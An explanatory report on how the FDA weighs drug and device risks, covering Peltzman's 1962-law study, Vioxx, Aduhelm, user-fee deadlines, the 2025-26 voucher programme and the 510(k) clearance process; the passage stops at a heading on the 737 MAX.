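Suppose a drug kills one in every 1,000 people who take it. If it also keeps an extra 100 of every 1,000 patients with pancreatic cancer alive for another year, most of these patients would want it. If it only relieves headaches, 1,000 of every million users would die for relief they could get from aspirin. The FDA could reasonably approve the drug for cancer and refuse it for headaches. The agency is even stricter about preventive medicines, because many of the people who take them are healthy.

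The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks across the whole group of intended patients. So it may refuse a drug that some desperate patients would accept, if serious harm is common and nobody can predict who will suffer it. A company can sometimes still win approval by finding a group of patients who benefit more, or a lower dose that works almost as well. A drug that quickly relieves symptoms also has an advantage, because patients it doesn't help can stop taking it before they run much risk.

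The FDA sometimes also considers harm to people other than the patient. When it assesses an opioid painkiller, for example, it considers the danger that someone else will take the pills.

### What did the 1962 law cost?

Peltzman, an economist, tried to determine whether consumers gained from the effectiveness rule. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a new active ingredient. From 1963 to 1970, they introduced 16.1. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, or 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law.

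The loss of these drugs matters only if they were useful, so Peltzman estimated their consumer surplus, the most that buyers would have paid for a drug minus what they did pay. By this measure, each year's new drugs were worth $51.9 million a year to consumers before the law and $9.9 million afterwards. The difference of $42 million recurs for as long as people use the drugs. At a discount rate of 10%, losing $42 million a year permanently is equivalent to losing $420 million today. For comparison, Americans spent about $5.2 billion on prescriptions in 1970.

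Peltzman then looked for the savings. If advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, they should have abandoned many new drugs after a few years' experience. New drugs from 1960 to 1962 had 8.3% of their markets one year after launch and the same share after four years. A small fall in their relative price suggested that consumers had wasted only $0.4 million in the first year. After allowing for such waste and for changes in demand, Peltzman estimated the net loss at $330 million to $400 million for each year's new drugs, equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

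McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) challenged *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* in the journal that had published it. The savings are the weakest part of the estimate, because doctors often cannot tell from experience whether a drug works. Many patients recover anyway, and a doctor may credit a useless pill for years. When the FDA applied the new standard to drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many of these were combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman's main estimate leaves out, but it still seems unlikely that waste was close to zero.

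Peltzman's explanation for the fall in new drugs is also uncertain. Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the new law. Peltzman compared the United States with Britain and found that the American flow of new drugs fell from 1.13 times the British flow to 0.52 times. This is good evidence that something specific to the United States mattered. But the American flow fell by nearly two-thirds, which implies that the British flow also fell, by roughly a fifth. Peltzman suggests that the American law also discouraged British companies, which sold many of their drugs in the United States. The drug safety committee that Britain set up after thalidomide may also explain some of the British fall.

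Drug development certainly became more expensive. A 1985 essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, while prices in general had roughly doubled. Peltzman's study probably shows that the 1962 law kept some useful drugs from patients, but the size of the net loss depends heavily on how quickly doctors learn. The study also leaves out the law's effects on safety, which Peltzman covered in a separate work.

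### Beta blockers

Critics of the FDA often measure the harm from delay in lives instead of dollars. Their best-known example is beta blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Propranolol went on sale in Britain in 1965. The FDA approved it for irregular heartbeats in 1967, for angina in 1973 and for high blood pressure in 1976. By then British doctors could choose among several beta blockers, while American doctors did not get a second one until 1978. Some beta blockers had caused tumours in animals, and the FDA wanted long animal studies before it approved more.

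The largest estimates of lost lives are for heart attack survivors. In April 1981 Norwegian researchers published a trial of timolol, another beta blocker, in 1,884 survivors. Over an average of 17 months, 152 of the 939 patients on a placebo died, compared with 98 of the 945 on timolol, or about 58 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients treated. If 100,000 Americans a year could have benefited equally, each year of delay would have led to about 5,800 preventable deaths. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, had earlier estimated that a related drug, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

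The length of the delay is harder to establish. The FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors in November 1981, only seven months after the Norwegian results. Critics who argue that Americans lost many years of treatment have to count from earlier, weaker evidence, such as a 1975 trial of practolol. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. If the FDA had approved practolol as quickly as Britain did, some Americans would have suffered these injuries too.

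The case that refusal was wrong is stronger for angina and high blood pressure, where American patients waited years for a drug that British doctors were already using. Any estimate of lives lost also depends on how many doctors would have prescribed the drugs. *A Deadly Caution* (FEE, 2015) says patients who die waiting for a drug fill "an invisible graveyard". These deaths are hard to identify, which is another reason estimates of their number vary so much.

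### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. It caused fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. In 2000 Merck published a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, in which 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right. The FDA added information about the heart risk to the label in April 2002.

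The answer came from a trial that Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. It had 2,586 patients, about half of them on a placebo. Forty-six patients on Vioxx suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than five years on the market.

David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They multiplied the increase in risk in the trials by the number of Americans who had taken the drug. This assumes that ordinary patients faced the same added risk as people in the trials, but even a much smaller figure would mean that one approval did very great harm.

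Doctors could hardly have noticed the problem themselves. In the bowel trial, Vioxx caused about seven extra events a year for every 1,000 patients. A doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have seen about one extra event every three years, among older people who often have heart attacks anyway. Peltzman's assumption that users learn from experience fails badly for a harm like this.

Even with all the evidence available, experts disagreed about whether approving Vioxx was a mistake. In February 2005 an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return to the market, but Merck did not bring it back. Some patients got no relief from other painkillers or could not tolerate them, and a label restricting Vioxx to those patients might have done more good than harm.

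### Promised studies that arrive late

Phase III trials are too small to find many rare harms. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, examined the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had tested the effectiveness of the typical drug on 580 patients if it went through standard review, and on 104 if the FDA had expedited it. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a group of 580 patients has a 56% chance of containing no cases, and a group of 104 has a 90% chance.

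The FDA tried to fill the gaps by requiring 85 further studies after approval. By 2013, companies had fulfilled 26 of these requirements, or 31%, and had submitted another eight for the agency to review. After five years, the FDA still had no final results for the other 51. Some of those studies may have had later deadlines, so companies did not necessarily break the rules in all 51 cases. But doctors were prescribing the drugs without the missing information. During the same period, five drugs received a new or expanded boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

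These drugs came after Congress responded to Vioxx in 2007 by giving the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes after approval. A company has less reason to finish a study quickly once its drug is on sale, since a good result may add little revenue and a bad one could end sales. The FDA's strongest threat is to withdraw the drug if the study is late, but that threat is often not credible because withdrawal would hurt patients who depend on the drug.

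### How strict should a trial be?

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how large a risk of approving a useless drug a regulator should accept for each disease to minimize expected harm to patients. The conventional limit is 2.5%, whether the disease is mild or fatal. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) sets out the method and the results for 25 leading causes of death.

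They assume that a drug has an even chance of working. If it does not work, it still has side effects, and approving it costs each patient 0.07 on a scale where perfect health is 0 and death is 1. If it does work, refusing it costs each patient the severity of the disease, which they calculate as

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

The numbers are annual rates for the United States. Years lived with disability give more weight to worse conditions. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, while prostate cancer has a severity of 0.05 because most men who have it live with it for years.

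As with Heron, the regulator should approve a drug if the probability that it works is above a threshold, which here is 0.07 / (0.07 + severity). The threshold is 58% for prostate cancer but only 9% for pancreatic cancer, so the regulator should approve some pancreatic cancer drugs that probably do not work.

A bigger trial makes both errors rarer, but more patients take the drug during the trial if it is useless, and everyone else waits longer for it if it works. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that the delay from each extra 1,000 patients per group loses 4% of the drug's total benefit. They choose the trial size and pass mark that together do the least harm.

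| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Compared with 2.5% | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 11 times as high | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | Nearly 7 times | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | About 3 times | 1,633 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | Twice | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | Slightly higher | 2,087 |
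| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | About half | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | About half | 2,414 |

In the 2019 version, the best limit is between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. In the earlier version, the conventional limit is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer. *A Deadly Caution* cites the study to support its claim that the FDA is far too conservative, but the study suggests the opposite for these five diseases. The study also implies that many trials are too small. A conventional trial with 1,345 patients per group misses one in ten effective drugs, while the best trials for nearly all the diseases would miss fewer than one in fifty.

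The exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. Montazerhodjat and Lo treat refusing an effective drug as if it harmed patients by the whole burden of the disease, although most new drugs remove only part of it. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the harm from refusing it would be about 0.07 instead of 0.71. For a type of viral pneumonia with that severity and a similar number of patients, the study's result is 4.5%, which is still above 2.5% but far below 27.9%.

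The recommended limit also depends on the assumption that each drug has an even chance of working. Under that assumption, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed the recommended test would be useless. If only one candidate in ten worked, 72% of the drugs that passed the same test would be useless, and the best limit would be stricter.

A looser test could lower the proportion of candidate drugs that work by encouraging companies to test drugs they know are useless. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) analyses companies that know more about their drugs than the regulator does, and uses $50 million as a cautious figure for the cost of Phase III trials. A company can expect to profit from testing a useless drug if approval is worth more than $50 million divided by the drug's chance of passing. Raising that chance from 2.5% to 27.9% cuts the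 threshold from $2 billion to about $180 million, so many more useless drugs would be worth testing. Lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay would discourage some of this testing.

The FDA is already more lenient with drugs for serious diseases, but mostly by accepting smaller trials or indirect signs of benefit, as in its accelerated approval programme. Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the agency's published rules that it also relaxes the 2.5% limit. A limit that varied openly with the disease would show how the FDA was weighing the two errors.

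### Would patients be better off without approval?

Some critics think the FDA does more harm than good. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) bases this claim on three comparisons: the United States before and after 1962, when the FDA began requiring proof that drugs work; the United States and other countries; and approved and off-label uses of the same drugs. None of these compares approval with no approval, because the FDA could already block unsafe drugs before 1962, the other countries had their own drug regulators, and drugs prescribed off-label had passed a safety review for another use. The comparisons could show that the effectiveness rule is too burdensome or that the FDA is too slow, but they cannot show that patients would be safer if companies could sell drugs without approval.

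The benefits of approval are at least as hard to measure as its costs. An FDA teaching case describes tens of thousands of potential drugs entering laboratories and most never reaching human testing. Companies abandon some dangerous compounds because they know the FDA would refuse them. They would abandon others anyway, for fear of lawsuits or because the drugs plainly do not work. Nobody knows how large each group is, so nobody can reliably compare the lives approval saves with the lives lost to delay.

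The individual cases are more useful for deciding how to improve approval. Merck would presumably have sold Vioxx if the FDA had not existed, and patients would have suffered at least as much harm. The Vioxx case therefore supports larger safety studies and faster action after launch, but not abolishing review before launch. The slow approval of propranolol for angina suggests making more use of evidence from countries where patients are already taking a drug.

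## How have patients, companies and politicians changed drug decisions?

Regulators cannot determine from trial results how much risk is acceptable, and everyone with a stake in a drug tries to influence that judgment. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want and that officials run it largely for the industry's benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. A single decision may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a company, which can afford lobbyists and lawyers, while each patient or taxpayer has too little at stake to organise.

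Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, offers a different explanation in *Reputation and Power*. He argues that FDA officials protect the agency's reputation because much of its power depends on it. Congress hesitates to overrule an agency that voters trust, and companies follow even its informal advice. The agency has several audiences. Scientists care about its methods and companies want it to be predictable, but the public sees little of either. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter attributes the FDA's standing with the public to a belief that it has kept people safe. If this account is right, the FDA is likely to be cautious while people mainly fear dangerous drugs, and to speed up when somebody can show the public that delay is killing patients.

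The two theories can be hard to tell apart. If the FDA approves the first drug for a disease on weaker evidence than later ones, the first company gets some protection from competitors, which looks like capture. But a regulator who cared only about patients might do the same. Suppose a bad drug causes a harm of 1 and the first good one brings a benefit of 9. By the formula used for Heron, the regulator should approve the first drug if it is more than 10% likely to be good. Once patients have that drug, a second good one may add a benefit of only 1, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

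The Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* treats Carpenter's history as a story of regulators extending their own power. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the scholarship but argues that it does not explain regulators' motives well. The FDA has so many audiences that almost any decision will please one of them, so Carpenter's theory is more convincing when an audience's pressure clearly came before a change in the FDA's behaviour.

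### AIDS patients and earlier access

In September 1986 researchers stopped a trial of AZT early because only one of the 145 patients taking it had died, compared with 19 of the 137 on a placebo. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, just six months later. But the next drugs looked likely to take years, and many patients could not join a trial because they were too ill or lived too far away.

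On 11 October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters, many from the activist group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Police arrested about 175 of them. The activists had studied the agency's rules and made specific demands, including access to experimental drugs for people excluded from trials. Unlike most people harmed by slow approvals, these patients knew which drugs they were waiting for and could tell reporters.

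The activists had allies who wanted less regulation for other reasons. A White House task force under Vice President George H. W. Bush was also pressing for faster approvals, and the FDA had already widened access to experimental drugs in 1987, so the protests probably sped up a change that had already begun.

Expanded access lets patients take an unapproved drug outside a trial if they have a serious disease, no satisfactory treatment and no way to join a trial. The doctor first asks the company for the drug, and the company may refuse. If it agrees, the doctor applies to the FDA, which checks that the possible benefit justifies the risk and that the arrangement will not interfere with the trials. The FDA allows nearly all of these requests, so the company is often the bigger obstacle. More than 20,000 people took didanosine, the second AIDS drug, under such arrangements before the FDA approved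 it in 1991. They had no comparison group, so doctors could learn about side effects from them but not much about whether the drug worked.

A company normally has to show that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better before selling it. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, the company can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. For HIV, the surrogate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. A trial can detect a rise in CD4 cells within months but may need years to show a fall in deaths. The company has to complete that longer trial after approval, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

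Surrogate measures such as CD4 counts can mislead. The Concorde trial, in Britain, Ireland and France, gave AZT either immediately or later to 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of the people who had started immediately were alive, compared with 94% of those who had waited. Relying on surrogates did serve patients very well in 1996, when the FDA approved indinavir, one of the first protease inhibitors, in 42 days. Longer trials confirmed that combinations including these drugs kept people alive.

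### Industry money and deadlines

AIDS activists wanted the FDA to accept less evidence before a drug went on sale. Companies also wanted it to review the evidence faster. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency promises to decide most applications by a deadline. In 1997, Congress shortened the standard deadline to the present 10 months, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error* (2008).

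A missed deadline no longer puts the drug on the market, as it did under the 1938 law. But the FDA puts part of its budget at risk if it keeps missing its targets, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated those targets with the industry. The fees make up more than half of the budget for drug reviews, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026).

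The Prescription Drug User Fee Act sped up reviews. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the law. Most of the law's effect came in the first five years.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, examined whether faster drug approval was worth the risk. They estimated that it saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most about 56,000. By these figures, the benefit was at least three times the harm. They calculated the years saved by estimating the economic gain to patients and companies and converting it into years of life, rather than by counting patients who lived longer, so some of the apparent health benefit is company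 profit.

The estimate of harm covers only drugs that companies submitted in the law's first ten years and later withdrew for safety reasons, so it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. The total also depends heavily on Vioxx, which the FDA reviewed in this period. If Graham's lower estimate of 88,000 cases of serious heart disease is right, and each case shortened the patient's life by eight months on average, Vioxx alone would account for more than 56,000 lost years of life. Most of that harm would probably have happened under a slower review too, only later, so it would be wrong to blame the fees for all of it. The law may well have done more good than harm, but the ratio of three to one is uncertain.

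In March 2008, Carpenter, the medical student Evan Zucker and the physician Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the deadlines had caused approvals to bunch up in the final weeks. Drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the rate was 14% for these drugs and 3% for others.

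The FDA disputed the result and pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said some were also missing from the FDA's own records. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The rate for drugs approved near a deadline was now three times that of the others, down from nearly five times. These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second.

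The correction left the cause of the gap unclear. Reviewers under pressure may have overlooked problems or stopped asking questions. But drugs with doubtful evidence take longer to review, so they would tend to reach the deadline even if nobody rushed. The bunching is good evidence that deadlines changed how the FDA worked, but weaker evidence that they made drugs more dangerous.

These results are compatible with Philipson's, because hiring more reviewers can help patients on average even if a fixed deadline leads to some bad decisions. Congress could keep the fees and let reviewers extend the deadline for a difficult drug if they explain why.

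### Aduhelm

Aduhelm is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two identical trials with about 1,640 patients each. It stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis suggested neither would succeed. Seven months later, Biogen announced that a larger dataset had changed the result of one trial. Patients on the high dose in that trial had declined 22% less over 18 months than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, the high dose did slightly worse than the placebo. About 40% of patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain, mostly without symptoms, compared with about 10% on the placebo.

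In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked, given that the other trial had failed. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway, through accelerated approval, on the grounds that a fall in amyloid was reasonably likely to predict a slower decline. FDA officials had told the advisers that they were not relying on amyloid in this way, so the committee never voted on the argument that the FDA used. Three advisers resigned. The agency gave Biogen until 2030 to report whether the drug benefited patients.

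Biogen priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year, then halved the price within months. The FDA had accepted a surrogate measure, but Medicare, the government insurance programme that covers most Alzheimer's patients, wanted evidence that the drug benefited patients. In April 2022 Medicare decided to pay for Aduhelm only in clinical trials, and few patients ever took it.

Two House committees investigated the FDA's approval of Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, and reported in December 2022 that it had been "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year. The FDA and Biogen had also written a joint briefing document for the agency's advisers, so the advisers did not get a fully independent account of the evidence. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the trial meant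 to confirm its benefit, saying it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's drugs.

The FDA's close work with Biogen fits the capture theory, but patient groups, including the Alzheimer's Association, had also campaigned for approval. The theory about amyloid gained some support in 2022, when a similar antibody, Leqembi, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial. The FDA gave Leqembi full approval the next year. Even if officials were right that removing amyloid helps some patients, they may have been wrong to approve Aduhelm on the evidence they had.

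### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA's new commissioner, Marty Makary, launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme. The FDA promised companies with a voucher a decision on a particular drug in one to two months. Unlike the FDA's existing six-month priority review, a voucher could also be a reward for moving production to the United States or cutting prices. According to Skadden's *New FDA Approach to Drug Prices Adds Uncertainty to Drug Approval Process*, a company could qualify by lowering the prices of its other drugs, without cutting the price of the one under review.

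| | Ordinary priority review | Voucher review |
|---|---|---|
| Main qualification | A possible improvement in treating a serious disease | Any of five "national priorities", including affordability |
| Target time | Six months after the FDA accepts the application | One to two months |
| Legal basis | Acts of Congress | No specific law |
| Who chooses the drug | FDA staff, using published criteria | Senior officials, whose reasons remain internal |

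Makary valued a voucher at more than $100 million, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. The White House used vouchers in its price negotiations. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk in time for the president's news conference announcing cheaper obesity drugs from both companies.

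Lilly then used its voucher to press for a quick decision on its obesity pill. FDA reviewers had set a target of 20 May 2026. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Lilly wanted an answer by 30 March and had mentioned its White House deal in messages to FDA staff. Reviewers normally spend 60 days checking whether an application is complete. Lilly asked for one week and, after a disagreement, got two. Someone involved in the review told Perrone that important chemical data seemed to be missing, and that a senior official had said staff could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The FDA later approved the pill.

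According to Perrone's sources, the programme also gave the decision to a committee of senior officials, who voted on each drug, while the scientists who had examined the data had no vote. The FDA says instead that reviewers made independent recommendations, the committee discussed them, and the relevant FDA centre made the final decision under the usual standards (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Perrone reports that two senior officials declined to sign the programme's approvals because they were worried about its legality.

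The FDA awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026. McGovern reports that several arrived at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. They include the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness. But a voucher did not guarantee quick approval. In January, Reuters reported that the FDA had delayed two reviews after its scientists raised concerns, including about the death of a patient taking one of the drugs.

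Nobody yet knows whether the faster reviews missed more safety problems. As with Vioxx, problems can take years to emerge, and 12 drugs are too few to reveal a modest rise in the rate of serious ones. If 5% of ordinary approvals later prove to have serious problems and voucher drugs have the same rate, there is a 54% chance that none of the 12 will. If the rate for voucher drugs were 15%, that chance would still be 14%.

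Companies also took disputes over other drugs to the White House. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because it objected to the comparison vaccine in Moderna's trial. Moderna complained to the White House, and President Trump reportedly scolded Makary. The FDA then accepted a revised application, according to Fierce Biotech's *White House frustration fueled FDA's Moderna walkback*. The White House denied that it had intervened. Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's vaccine chief, had reportedly overruled the agency's reviewers to refuse the application, so political pressure may have restored the staff's decision.

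Politicians did not always get the outcome they promoted. In September 2025 the Trump administration presented leucovorin, a cheap generic drug, as a promising treatment for autism. The FDA declined to approve it for autism in March 2026, according to Ars Technica's *FDA contradicts Trump admin, declines to approve generic drug for autism* (2026). By then new prescriptions for children had risen sharply, because doctors could prescribe it off-label.

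FDA Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026. The immediate reason, according to *F.D.A. Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Weeks of Pressure* (Jewett, 2026), was the administration's decision to authorise fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, which Makary opposed because they appeal to young people. Anti-abortion groups had also demanded Makary's dismissal over a slow review of the abortion pill mifepristone, and biotechnology investors had complained about rejected drugs.

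The new leadership reconsidered some of those rejections. BioCentury's *FDA reviving drugs derailed under Makary and Prasad* (2026) reports that by June the FDA had approved, revived or reopened the way for at least seven treatments that had suffered setbacks under Makary. One was Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma, which the FDA had rejected twice. All the patients in the trial had received it with another cancer drug, so reviewers could not tell which drug had shrunk the tumours. Replimune reported that 33.6% of patients had responded, while a stricter FDA analysis put the figure at 15.7%.

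In July, the agency asked its advisers whether even the lower figure would be worthwhile for patients. They voted 10 to 3 that it would, after hearing from patients and caregivers. Rao (2026), in *The FDA AdComm Reboot*, considers this testimony particularly persuasive. A week later the FDA granted accelerated approval and put a response rate of 24.2% on the label. The trial that will show whether patients live longer had enrolled about a third of its planned patients, and its main results are expected in 2030, according to Fierce Pharma's *Replimune secures FDA approval for melanoma therapy Tudriqev after long regulatory battle*. The approval may prove correct, but the main uncertainty about the treatment has remained since reviewers first rejected it in July 2025.

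The voucher programme may be over. Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved it, but the health department says it is continuing. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left, and staff scientists are again managing the remaining reviews. The agency has also had no permanent commissioner since he left. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November after her views on vaccines, abortion drugs and flavoured vapes cost her Senate support, according to *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026).

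### The rules that give each group influence

Companies gained influence over funding because the FDA negotiates its review targets with the industry that pays the fees. The fee agreement is next due for renewal by 30 September 2027. Congress could weaken this influence by setting the fees for longer periods, or by paying reviewers from general taxation. But politicians who dislike a decision can threaten a tax-funded budget.

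Who benefits from a deadline depends on what happens when officials run out of time. Under the 1938 law, the company benefited. Today an FDA reviewer can meet the deadline by rejecting the drug, so the effect depends on whether the agency is more afraid of approving a bad drug or rejecting a good one. A shorter deadline is also harder to meet safely when a regulator has lost many of its staff. Perrone reports that a fifth of the FDA drug centre's staff left in the year before January 2026.

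AIDS activists won places for patients on advisory committees. Patient representatives can usually vote, while industry representatives cannot. But the FDA decides whether to call a meeting and what to ask, which can matter more than who sits on the committee. The FDA did not put the argument about amyloid to its Aduhelm advisers, who might have rejected it. The Replimune advisers voted on whether a modest response was worth having, a question patients could help answer.

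When a regulator publishes its reasons, it is harder for a company or politician to misrepresent a decision. The FDA traditionally kept its rejection letters confidential, so investors and patients often had only the company's account. It began publishing many of the letters in 2025 but appears to have paused, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). The agency never published its reasons for choosing particular drugs for vouchers. Critics object to this secrecy, and to similar secrecy in the government's handling of AI releases.

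A company that disagrees with the FDA can ask for a meeting, appeal to more senior officials and eventually go to court. Patients who want a rejected drug have no comparable right of appeal, although they can testify or talk to reporters. When the White House also hears complaints, companies have a reason to pay for access to it. *Pharma lobbyists focus on a surprising new target* (Payne and Lawrence, 2026) reports that drug companies paid three lobbying firms close to the White House nearly $11.7 million in 2025, up from $2.2 million in 2024. A quick appeal to scientists who had not made the original decision, and who published their reasons, could have corrected a mistake about Moderna's vaccine without involving the president. Companies that could not get the president's attention could also have used such an appeal.

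## What do devices, aircraft, reactors and supervised trials add?

Companies and politicians fought hard over drugs like Aduhelm partly because one FDA decision opens the whole market. Other regimes divide the decision up. The FDA lets most simple medical devices go on sale without review, aircraft makers employ people who sign documents on the regulator's behalf, and California let driverless taxis onto its streets a few at a time. Nuclear regulation is closer to drug approval, and critics have long accused nuclear regulators of worrying only about wrongly approving reactors.

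### Medical devices

Congress gave the FDA broad power over medical devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield had injured thousands of women. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as bandages, must follow basic manufacturing rules but can usually start selling without the FDA's permission. Most Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, need FDA clearance. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, keep people alive or could do serious harm if they failed, and they generally need full premarket approval.

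A medical device's class depends on what it is for. A program that only stores X-rays may not need review, but one that looks for tumours in them does. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which recommends premarket approval for general-purpose AI models, notes that the FDA can mostly judge a device in a narrow context because its use is narrow.

Full premarket approval works much like drug approval. The maker usually runs a clinical trial, and the FDA examines the data. The standard fee was about $540,000 in fiscal year 2025, compared with about $24,000 for clearance.

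Clearance usually follows a process called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, which the FDA calls the predicate, and both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no new kinds of safety question. Laboratory tests often suffice as evidence. Nearly all of the AI-enabled devices that *Certified Safe* counted as approved went through this process, so the FDA cleared them rather than approved them.

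The process lets a company sell a redesigned thermometer without running a clinical trial. Its weakness is that the predicate may never have had a trial either. Devices already on sale in 1976 could serve as predicates without any review, and each newly cleared device can become a predicate for the next. Suppose each generation of an implant is 5% less durable than the last, a difference too small for the tests to detect. After ten generations, the implant would be about 60% as durable as the original, even though each version passed its comparison with the one before.

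DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip, which had a metal ball in a metal cup, reached American patients without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, when British records showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years. Researchers later traced its chain of predicates through 95 devices and more than five decades. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, concluded that the 510(k) process could not reliably establish that devices were safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. It did not conclude that most cleared devices were dangerous, and the FDA kept 510(k). In 2016 the agency began requiring full approval for hips of this type.

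Courts partly make up for the lighter review of cleared devices. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that full premarket approval protects a device's maker from many state-law suits. Makers of cleared devices have much less protection. DePuy agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to settle some 8,000 claims.

### Approving software updates in advance

A maker normally has to return to the FDA before making a significant change to a device. That is a heavy burden for developers of AI software, who may want to retrain it several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a range of future changes along with the original device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their effects.

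The maker of a program that looks for lung tumours on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and promise to release an update only if it finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fresh set of images, with no more false alarms than before. The maker would also have to consider whether better results on new scanners could mean worse results on old ones. An update that passes can be released without another application, but one that extends the program to children needs a new application because the plan didn't cover them.

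These plans apply to all the main routes to market, including 510(k), so makers don't have to wait months for a review of each update. But the plans work only for changes the maker can describe in advance, and the maker runs the later tests itself. The FDA can inspect the records, but it trusts the company to apply the agreed test honestly.

### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

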